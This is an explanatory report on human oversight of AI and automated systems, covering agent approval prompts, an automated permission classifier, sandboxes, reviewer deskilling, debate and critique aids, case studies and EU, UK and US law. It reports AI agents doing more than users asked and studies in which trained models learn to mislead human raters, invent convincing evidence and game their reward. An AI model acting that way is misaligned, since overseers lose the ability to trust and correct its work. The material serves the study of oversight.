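Larger approvals are only safe if the agent hasn't done anything irreversible before the person looks. The firm's agent can prepare a suspension in advance, but it must not send the email before a person approves it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on the ones that can't.

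Approving more work at once can also hide mistakes in the details, as the flowcharts did. A moderator who approves a plan to "check earlier complaints" won't learn from the plan that the agent read the wrong customer's file. The firm would still need to compare the finished work with the plan, at least for a sample of accounts.

### Automated checks in place of prompts

Anthropic's alternative is to let its classifier answer most of the prompts. The version it described in March 2026 worked as follows.

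1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. For riskier actions, an AI model makes a quick decision to allow or block, leaning toward blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and a person takes over.

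The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one couldn't sway the decision. Human reviewers usually see these explanations.

On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

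At the time, Anthropic wrote that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, also advised using it in isolated environments. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. The earlier caution and the new default are compatible if hardly anyone reviews prompts carefully, and the test with 1,053 developers is the best evidence for that.

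The dispute over replacing human approval depends partly on which users the classifier is compared with. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions is a clear improvement for users who would otherwise approve everything, but may be worse for an engineer who studies every command on a live database. Adding a person to the classifier may also help less than it seems. In Anthropic's test, the developers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A person who saw only a few requests, each with a reason for concern, might do better, but the test didn't measure that.

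Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that automatic checking is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous instructions, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Ambiguous cases are harder than ordinary traffic, so the two rates don't contradict each other, but the classifier's average performance is a poor guide to how it handles unclear requests.

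The firm's choice depends on how much harm a miss would do. A classifier could reasonably decide whether the agent may look up a record or draft an email. To let it approve suspensions as well, the firm would need to run its own test on accounts like the charity's, because a classifier without access to an account's history would lack the same facts as a moderator reading a one-line prompt.

### Limits on what an agent can touch

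Limits on an agent's access work even when nobody is paying attention. A sandbox, for example, lets an agent run commands in an isolated space without reaching anything outside it. Willison prefers this approach and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Sandboxes restrict access that agents often need to do useful work. Anthropic describes them as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* adds that a sandbox protects people only if they have set it up correctly.

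Users can also limit an agent by writing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a design in which people without a software background write plain-language rules about which consequences to allow or prevent. The agent asks them when the rules don't settle a case, so vague rules would still leave them with prompts to answer.

Even good limits on what an agent can do leave some errors for people to find. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. If the firm let its agent suspend at most 50 accounts a day, for no more than 24 hours each, a mistake would do limited damage. The agent could still suspend the wrong 50 people, so moderators would have to review the suspensions before they became permanent.

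### Designing the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its human operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. A moderator who has approved an agent's suspensions for a year may no longer be good at deciding whom to suspend.

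They therefore want developers to treat the reviewer's needs as equal in importance to the agent's abilities. Their proposals include asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, or to name the assumption an approval depends on. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.

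These proposals come from a position paper, and few have been tested on people who oversee agents. Evidence from other kinds of review is mixed, and asking for a written reason on each of 480 prompts a day would make the overload worse. Such questions are practical only for decisions with serious consequences, and only after the firm has cut the number of decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The hidden-defect experiment gives their reply some support, since regular users of agents were no better at finding defects. But the experiment relied on participants' own reports of their experience, and it provides little evidence about the effect of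 years of practice.

Better explanations and records are necessary but probably not enough to solve the problem, because people rarely study them in detail and may trust the agent more just because it has provided them. The results with the redesigned trace support this view.

The last objection is that better-trained agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such agents would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that developers often train agents on the judgments of the same people whose attention is slipping. If moderators approve suspensions without reading them, and the firm treats each approval as a correct label, the agent learns to produce requests that moderators approve quickly. The firm can guard against this by having someone decide whether to suspend a random sample of the accounts without seeing the agent's proposals, and using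 those decisions as its ground truth.

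## Reviewing work that the reviewer cannot easily judge

Decisions that moderators make without seeing the agent's proposals are a good ground truth only if the moderators can judge the cases correctly themselves. Suppose a message offers shares in a wind farm that pay 9% a year. A moderator with the whole conversation and half an hour to review it may still not know whether the offer is a fraud, because that takes knowledge of finance. Shorter queues and better prompts don't solve this problem. It also affects people who rate chatbot answers, where it can change what the model learns.

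### Ratings that reward looking right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using a reward model learned from people's choices between answers. The chatbot learns to produce what raters prefer, which is the right answer only if raters can recognise it. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to favour the confident one. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they have the same gap in their knowledge.

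Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each task, people judged 250 answers from before the training and 250 from after, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes for each and could run the code.

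Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model only for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
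|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, task-specific reward** | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Reading, general reward** | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming** | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct hardly changed. The programmers put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the programmers wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. Reviewers had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, which is far too little time to read it, so those results partly reflect a lack of time.

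The experiment has a more serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. The code also never showed the passages to the reward model. As a result, the language model could learn only to be persuasive, not to be right. Wen and colleagues replied that they set the limits deliberately, since real raters can't check everything.

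Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the general-reward version with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of gaming the reward. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people. The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about cases in which neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right from wrong.

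Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on ratings raised the share of top-rated answers above 80%, but it also made misleading language more common, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

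AI models can easily mislead people who lack relevant knowledge, even without being trained on their ratings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true and false claims. Both kinds of argument were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answer. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive than arguments for true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

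### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

Hiring experts helps until the model's work becomes as hard for them to judge as the wind-farm offer is for the moderator. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists around the world. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

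At first, the researchers marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case. A reviewer who trusted the original solutions would have changed right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers could discover this because each problem had a definite answer, usually a number, so any disagreement was obvious. But if a model and an expert disagree about the best design for an experiment, the expert may just conclude that the model is wrong.

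Faulty answer keys are common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six such tests. In the three drawn from public exercises and exams, the model was wrong in only four of the 152 audited cases. Faulty questions, reference answers or grading explained the other 148. But for these three tests, the auditors checked only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. They would have missed any case in which the model made the same mistake as the answer key, so their corrections could only raise its score.

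Chandra and colleagues still want experts in the loop to choose worthwhile problems and to notice when a line of work should change direction. They acknowledge that this view is based on their own experience and conversations, and that they can't quantify it.

### How reviewers lose their skill

Working with a system can also make reviewers less able to judge it. They lose practice, as Bainbridge argued, and they are left with the hardest part of the job because designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. This happens to the message-screening firm's moderators if its classifier settles the obvious cases and they see only the doubtful ones. Its first moderators learned the job before the classifier arrived, so the firm may not notice the problem until it has to replace them.

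The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out growths. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI, either before or after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

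According to HMP Global Learning Network, the true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop. The study also involved only one AI system.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have searched less carefully without it because they had got used to waiting for it to point things out, not because they had lost skill. Romańczyk told *Fortune* (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance. A loss of skill would call for retraining, while a change in habits might reverse after a few weeks without AI.

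The firm's moderators would get some practice from the random sample of accounts they decide without the agent's proposals. If a specialist also checked those decisions every few months, the firm would find out whether the moderators were getting worse.

### What can help a reviewer

Several aids can make work easier to judge, but all of them leave something for a person to decide.

| Aid | What the reviewer gets | What a person must still judge |
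|---|---|---|
| **Critique** | A model's list of possible errors | Whether each error is real, and what the list leaves out |
| **Debate** | Two models' arguments for opposite answers | Which answer is right |
| **Smaller parts** | Separate steps to check | Each step, and whether together they settle the question |
| **Tests** | Results on chosen examples | Whether the examples cover what matters |
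| **Machine-checked proof** | A proof that a program has checked line by line | Whether the formal statement means what it should |

### Critiques by a model

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to comment on code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that each program had a known error to find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review.

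CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews also included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's did. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often, much like annotators who start from a model's suggestions.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. This comparison makes the critiques look better than they are, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers. The contractors found no serious problem in the other 76% of cases, so a reviewer who accepted every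 report would often have been misled.

More recent work suggests that better tools can help reviewers find errors, but that AI critiques may anchor their judgments. *ExCritique* (2026) tested a visual tool for examining AI-written explanations, and people found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but a firm that wants independent opinions should not give all its reviewers the same critique.

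### Two models arguing opposite sides

A critique gives the reviewer one side of the case. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about short stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate.

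The single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this can make advice look artificially bad, because a real assistant argues for the answer it favours. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from an older OpenAI model. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants were told that it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

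Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Reading both sides seems to have made them more sceptical of its correct answers too.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test of debate with people. Participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so 57.6% is not much better than chance.

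Khan and colleagues' judges probably did better because they could rely on quotations that a program had matched against the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such checks, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. If the firm had two models argue about the wind-farm offer, it should make them quote the conversation or official records and have a program check the quotations.

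Debate can also reduce how much a model games its ratings during training. When Kenton and colleagues had a second copy of their model criticise each solution, the AI judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every case by writing at length. The experiment used no human judges, so it can't show whether debate would make human raters harder to fool.

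### Splitting the work into smaller parts

A moderator who can't judge a wind-farm investment offer as a whole may be able to answer simpler questions, such as whether the seller is on the financial regulator's register, whether the message guarantees the return, and whether the money goes to an account in the seller's name.

Some of the mistakes in the physics test suggest why this could work. One problem required redoing a published five-dimensional calculation in four dimensions. Two weaker models reused the five-dimensional equations unchanged, a mistake that is easier to spot in that step than in the final number. One of the two also got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through to later ones.

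But the reviewer can only check the steps that are shown. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, found that models' remaining failures included missing arguments as well as faulty algebra. A neat list of steps can also give false reassurance, as the flowcharts of an agent's work did. Somebody who understands finance should therefore write the moderator's questions and use past cases to check that the answers separate frauds from genuine offers.

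### Tests and machine-checked proofs

A program can check some work without being persuaded by it. Kenton and colleagues trained a model by having a program compare its answers with the correct ones. The model reached 77.3% accuracy, higher than when it was trained with an AI judge, with or without debate. This method requires someone to know the correct answers already.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, which is how wrong programs got past Wen and colleagues' students and the programmers who missed hidden defects. *PHYRD* notes that a correct result does not prove that the reasoning behind it is valid. Automatic grading can also reject correct answers. In one test that Ansari and colleagues audited, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same quantity as √6P/18.

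Machine-checked proofs go furthest in replacing human judgment. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is or whether the reader could have found the proof.

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Chandra and colleagues cite formal proofs of results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. They also note that some of AI's recent mathematical results came from prompts by people with no formal mathematical expertise. A reviewer can rely on a machine-checked proof without following it, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal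 statement matches the question, because even a correct proof doesn't answer it if a definition leaves out the difficult case.

The firm could use the same method to prove that its software never lets the agent suspend more than 50 accounts a day, because that rule is easy to state exactly, but the firm can't formally define fraud. A program could look up the wind farm's seller on the regulator's register, but a fraudster can use the name of a registered company. The moderator would then have to contact the company or pass the case to someone who knows finance.

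## Giving the reviewer time, information and authority

A moderator can contact the wind farm's company only if the firm lets the message wait and allows the moderator to act on the answer. Reviewers have nominal control if they hold the formal right to overrule a system. They have actual control if they can notice an error in practice and stop it. Actual control requires:

- information about the case that doesn't come from the model
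- enough time to use it
- the competence to judge the case and to know how the system tends to fail
- the power to change the outcome
- no penalty for using that power.

A reviewer who lacks time, information or authority may get little use out of the other two. Investigators, courts and reporters have documented examples of each problem.

### Information and competence

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, after a facial recognition program matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photo. A security contractor, who had seen the same video but not the theft, then picked him out of a set of photographs. This was weak confirmation, because the program had searched for a face like the thief's, so the photographs were bound to include someone who resembled the thief. Under a 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit,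 Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need separate evidence, such as the suspect's location at the time.

The firm's moderators would be in the same position if they saw only the phrase that made the classifier flag a message, without the surrounding conversation.

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows that people can have full authority over a system but lack the competence to use it. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot (ordinary automation, not machine learning) switched off and handed control to the pilots. They put the plane into a stall and did not recognise it, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots at the controls had never trained in flying manually at high altitude.

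### Time

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that the process let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months of 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

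At about 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, the work of about 47 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments to physicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company told ProPublica that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the process, arguing that the suit was based on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how and when Cigna uses the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

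Cigna's defence is reasonable for approvals, since a patient loses nothing when a program pays a valid claim quickly. It is weaker for denials, because 1.2 seconds is too little time for a doctor to notice that the rule is wrong for a particular patient, and the review adds nothing if the rule is right. Cigna could reasonably argue that a clear rule needs no doctor, but patients should then know that the denial was automated.

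The average time per decision is easy to calculate from a system's logs, and it can show that reviews are too quick to be meaningful. A longer average doesn't prove that they are meaningful, because a moderator may leave a message open for a minute while looking at something else.

### The power to overrule, and freedom to use it

When a reviewer overrules the machine, that decision has to stop whatever the machine has started. In October 2025, an AI system monitoring the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. The school system's safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. But the principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers then handcuffed the student.

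The firm's moderators could face a smaller version of this problem. If the classifier removes a message and also lowers the sender's reputation score, restoring the message might leave the score low, and the sender might lose the account a week later. The firm needs to list everything a flag triggers and make sure that overruling the flag reverses all of it.

Reviewers may also have the power to overrule but be penalized for using it. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed claims at Cigna, told Rucker and Armstrong, in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that her managers cared more about speed than about being right. She said the way to meet her targets was to "Deny, deny, deny." Cigna threatened to fire her. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, Day alleged that a dashboard logged how long doctors took on each claim and that their speed affected raises and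 bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the dashboard scores to track individual doctors.

This is one former employee's account, and the company disputes it. But any target based on the number of cases closed creates the same pressure if one answer takes longer than the other. Suppose a moderator who must handle 60 messages an hour can confirm the classifier's flag with one click, but has to write a reason to reject it. Each rejection then loses the moderator time. The firm could instead ask for a reason on a random sample of both kinds of decision, so that confirming and rejecting take the same time on average.

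### Who takes the blame

Firms often hold reviewers responsible for errors the reviewers had little chance to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Air France crash, after which early accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to the automation that had left them out of practice.

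The best-known case involving an AI system is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The system had trouble classifying Herzberg and did not correctly predict her path. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the system was not designed to alert the operator, according to investigators' preliminary findings reported by Connecticut Public (2018).

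In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display, but police concluded that she had been watching a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

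Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's idea fits this case only partly. The operator could have seen Herzberg if she had been doing her job, so she was partly at fault. But Uber chose a design in which one person had to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happened, with no warning if something did. People are known to be bad at this, yet the legal penalty fell only on the operator.

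Crootof and colleagues propose holding reviewers responsible only when they are equipped to decide, which would prevent the worst cases. A firm that names its moderators as the decision-makers should also name the manager who sets their quotas, because that manager determines whether the moderators can do the job.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses several of the conditions for actual control. Its current text, published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand, overrule and stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this two-person check for policing, migration,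 border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. An arrest like Williams's could fall under that exception.

A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects overseers who often disagree with the machine. Providers only have to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, and the students whom Skitka taught about it still followed many wrong instructions.

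None of this was binding in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on benefits | 2 December 2027 |
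| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Benefits offices, whose mistakes have caused some of the worst scandals, can therefore keep using existing systems for almost four more years before they have to comply. Screening messages for threats and fraud is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the firm.

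The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

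The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could escape the ban by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a bank employee signs a refusal because the score is low.

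The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that member states had dropped this change from an early draft of their position. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on 21 October. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

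### What British and American rules require

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision came from profiling when they judge this. The Act also lets organisations make more automated decisions than before if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change makes sense if a well-run automated decision with a real right of appeal is better than an approval nobody thought about, but it puts much of the burden on the person affected.

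Some American states have written rules for particular industries. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers' algorithms from denying care as medically unnecessary on their own. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Arizona adopted a similar law in 2025 that also requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment.

California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, define human involvement more precisely. They cover technology that replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements match three of the conditions for actual control but leave out time and penalties. A doctor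 with 1.2 seconds per claim would still not count as involved, because nobody can analyse a patient's file in that time.

### Whether professionals correct discriminatory advice

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to prevent discrimination by AI. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether it does with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe three steps in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

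1. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, and also received a loan and decided how much to repay.
2. They trained models to predict how applicants would perform. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out both.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. A third of them had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's.

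The professionals knew which model they had, and the researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. That group still followed its model as often as the others followed the fair model, and rated it no less fair or accurate. Neither group followed the advice much. Even when the model's grades strongly favoured one applicant, professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

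Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, professionals chose women and Germans more often than equally qualified men and Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and turned into a preference for men with the generic one, mainly among male professionals. The disadvantage for Italians also grew with the generic model, and the fair model did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans. Professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with none, so human and machine biases combined instead of cancelling out.

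The professionals' performance was poor too. The table compares their results with what they would have achieved by always following the model.

| | Average repayment on a loan of 100 | Average sums done by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 109 | 59 |
| **Fair model, professionals' own choices** | 107 | 60 |
| **Fair model, if always followed** | 115 | 61 |
| **Generic model, professionals' own choices** | 110 | 60 |
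| **Generic model, if always followed** | 120 | 65 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection. The figures for following the models are probably too high, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not test them on others.

Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately showed the professionals only the characteristics that the models used, such as age, education and an interview score based on a questionnaire. This made the test hard for them. A real recruiter can also talk to a candidate or call a former employer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that oversight fails when the overseer has no information beyond what the model uses, but weaker evidence about recruiters in general.

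In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained some of the behaviour. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when they conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a system, and feedback on whether their decisions were right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking the final decisions for bias, because testing the model alone would miss any bias that people add.

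People followed biased advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and that their choices mirrored the bias in the AI's recommendations. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no reason based on merit to reject the advice. The two experiments differ in how far people followed a biased system, but human review did not remove the bias in either.

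### The argument that oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues more broadly against such policies. He reviewed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful.

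Green argues that people can't do what any of these policies ask of them. They defer to algorithms or overrule them when they shouldn't, and are poor at judging which advice is accurate. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can buy a tool too unreliable to use alone and answer critics by promising that an official makes the final decision. Responsibility for the tool's errors then falls on the official instead of the agency and the vendor.

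He proposes that institutions justify a system before relying on a person to correct it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the system only after the public and its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. Under this rule, Michigan's unemployment agency would have had to test how well its employees could spot MIDAS's false fraud findings before it sent any out.

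Green's evidence on deference is strong, but his conclusion depends on what the algorithm would replace. The professionals without AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also discriminated, so blocking a system until an agency has shown that its oversight works may preserve biased decisions that nobody measures. Agencies could also turn the justification into paperwork, as some do with existing reviews. But Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution that chose the system and can withdraw it, instead of on an employee who can only reject one result at a time.

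### What human review can offer besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still want a person involved, partly to hear appeals. Appeals help supply the information and time that routine review lacks. People who contest a decision usually bring facts that neither the model nor the first reviewer had, and reviewers can spend longer on each case because only contested decisions need a second look. But many people never appeal. Some never see the notice, as happened with MIDAS, and a patient may pay a small bill to avoid the trouble of disputing it.

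Another reason is accountability, although Elish warns about how organisations use this argument. Having a person answer for a decision is valuable if that person could have decided otherwise and the people who designed the process also have to answer for it.

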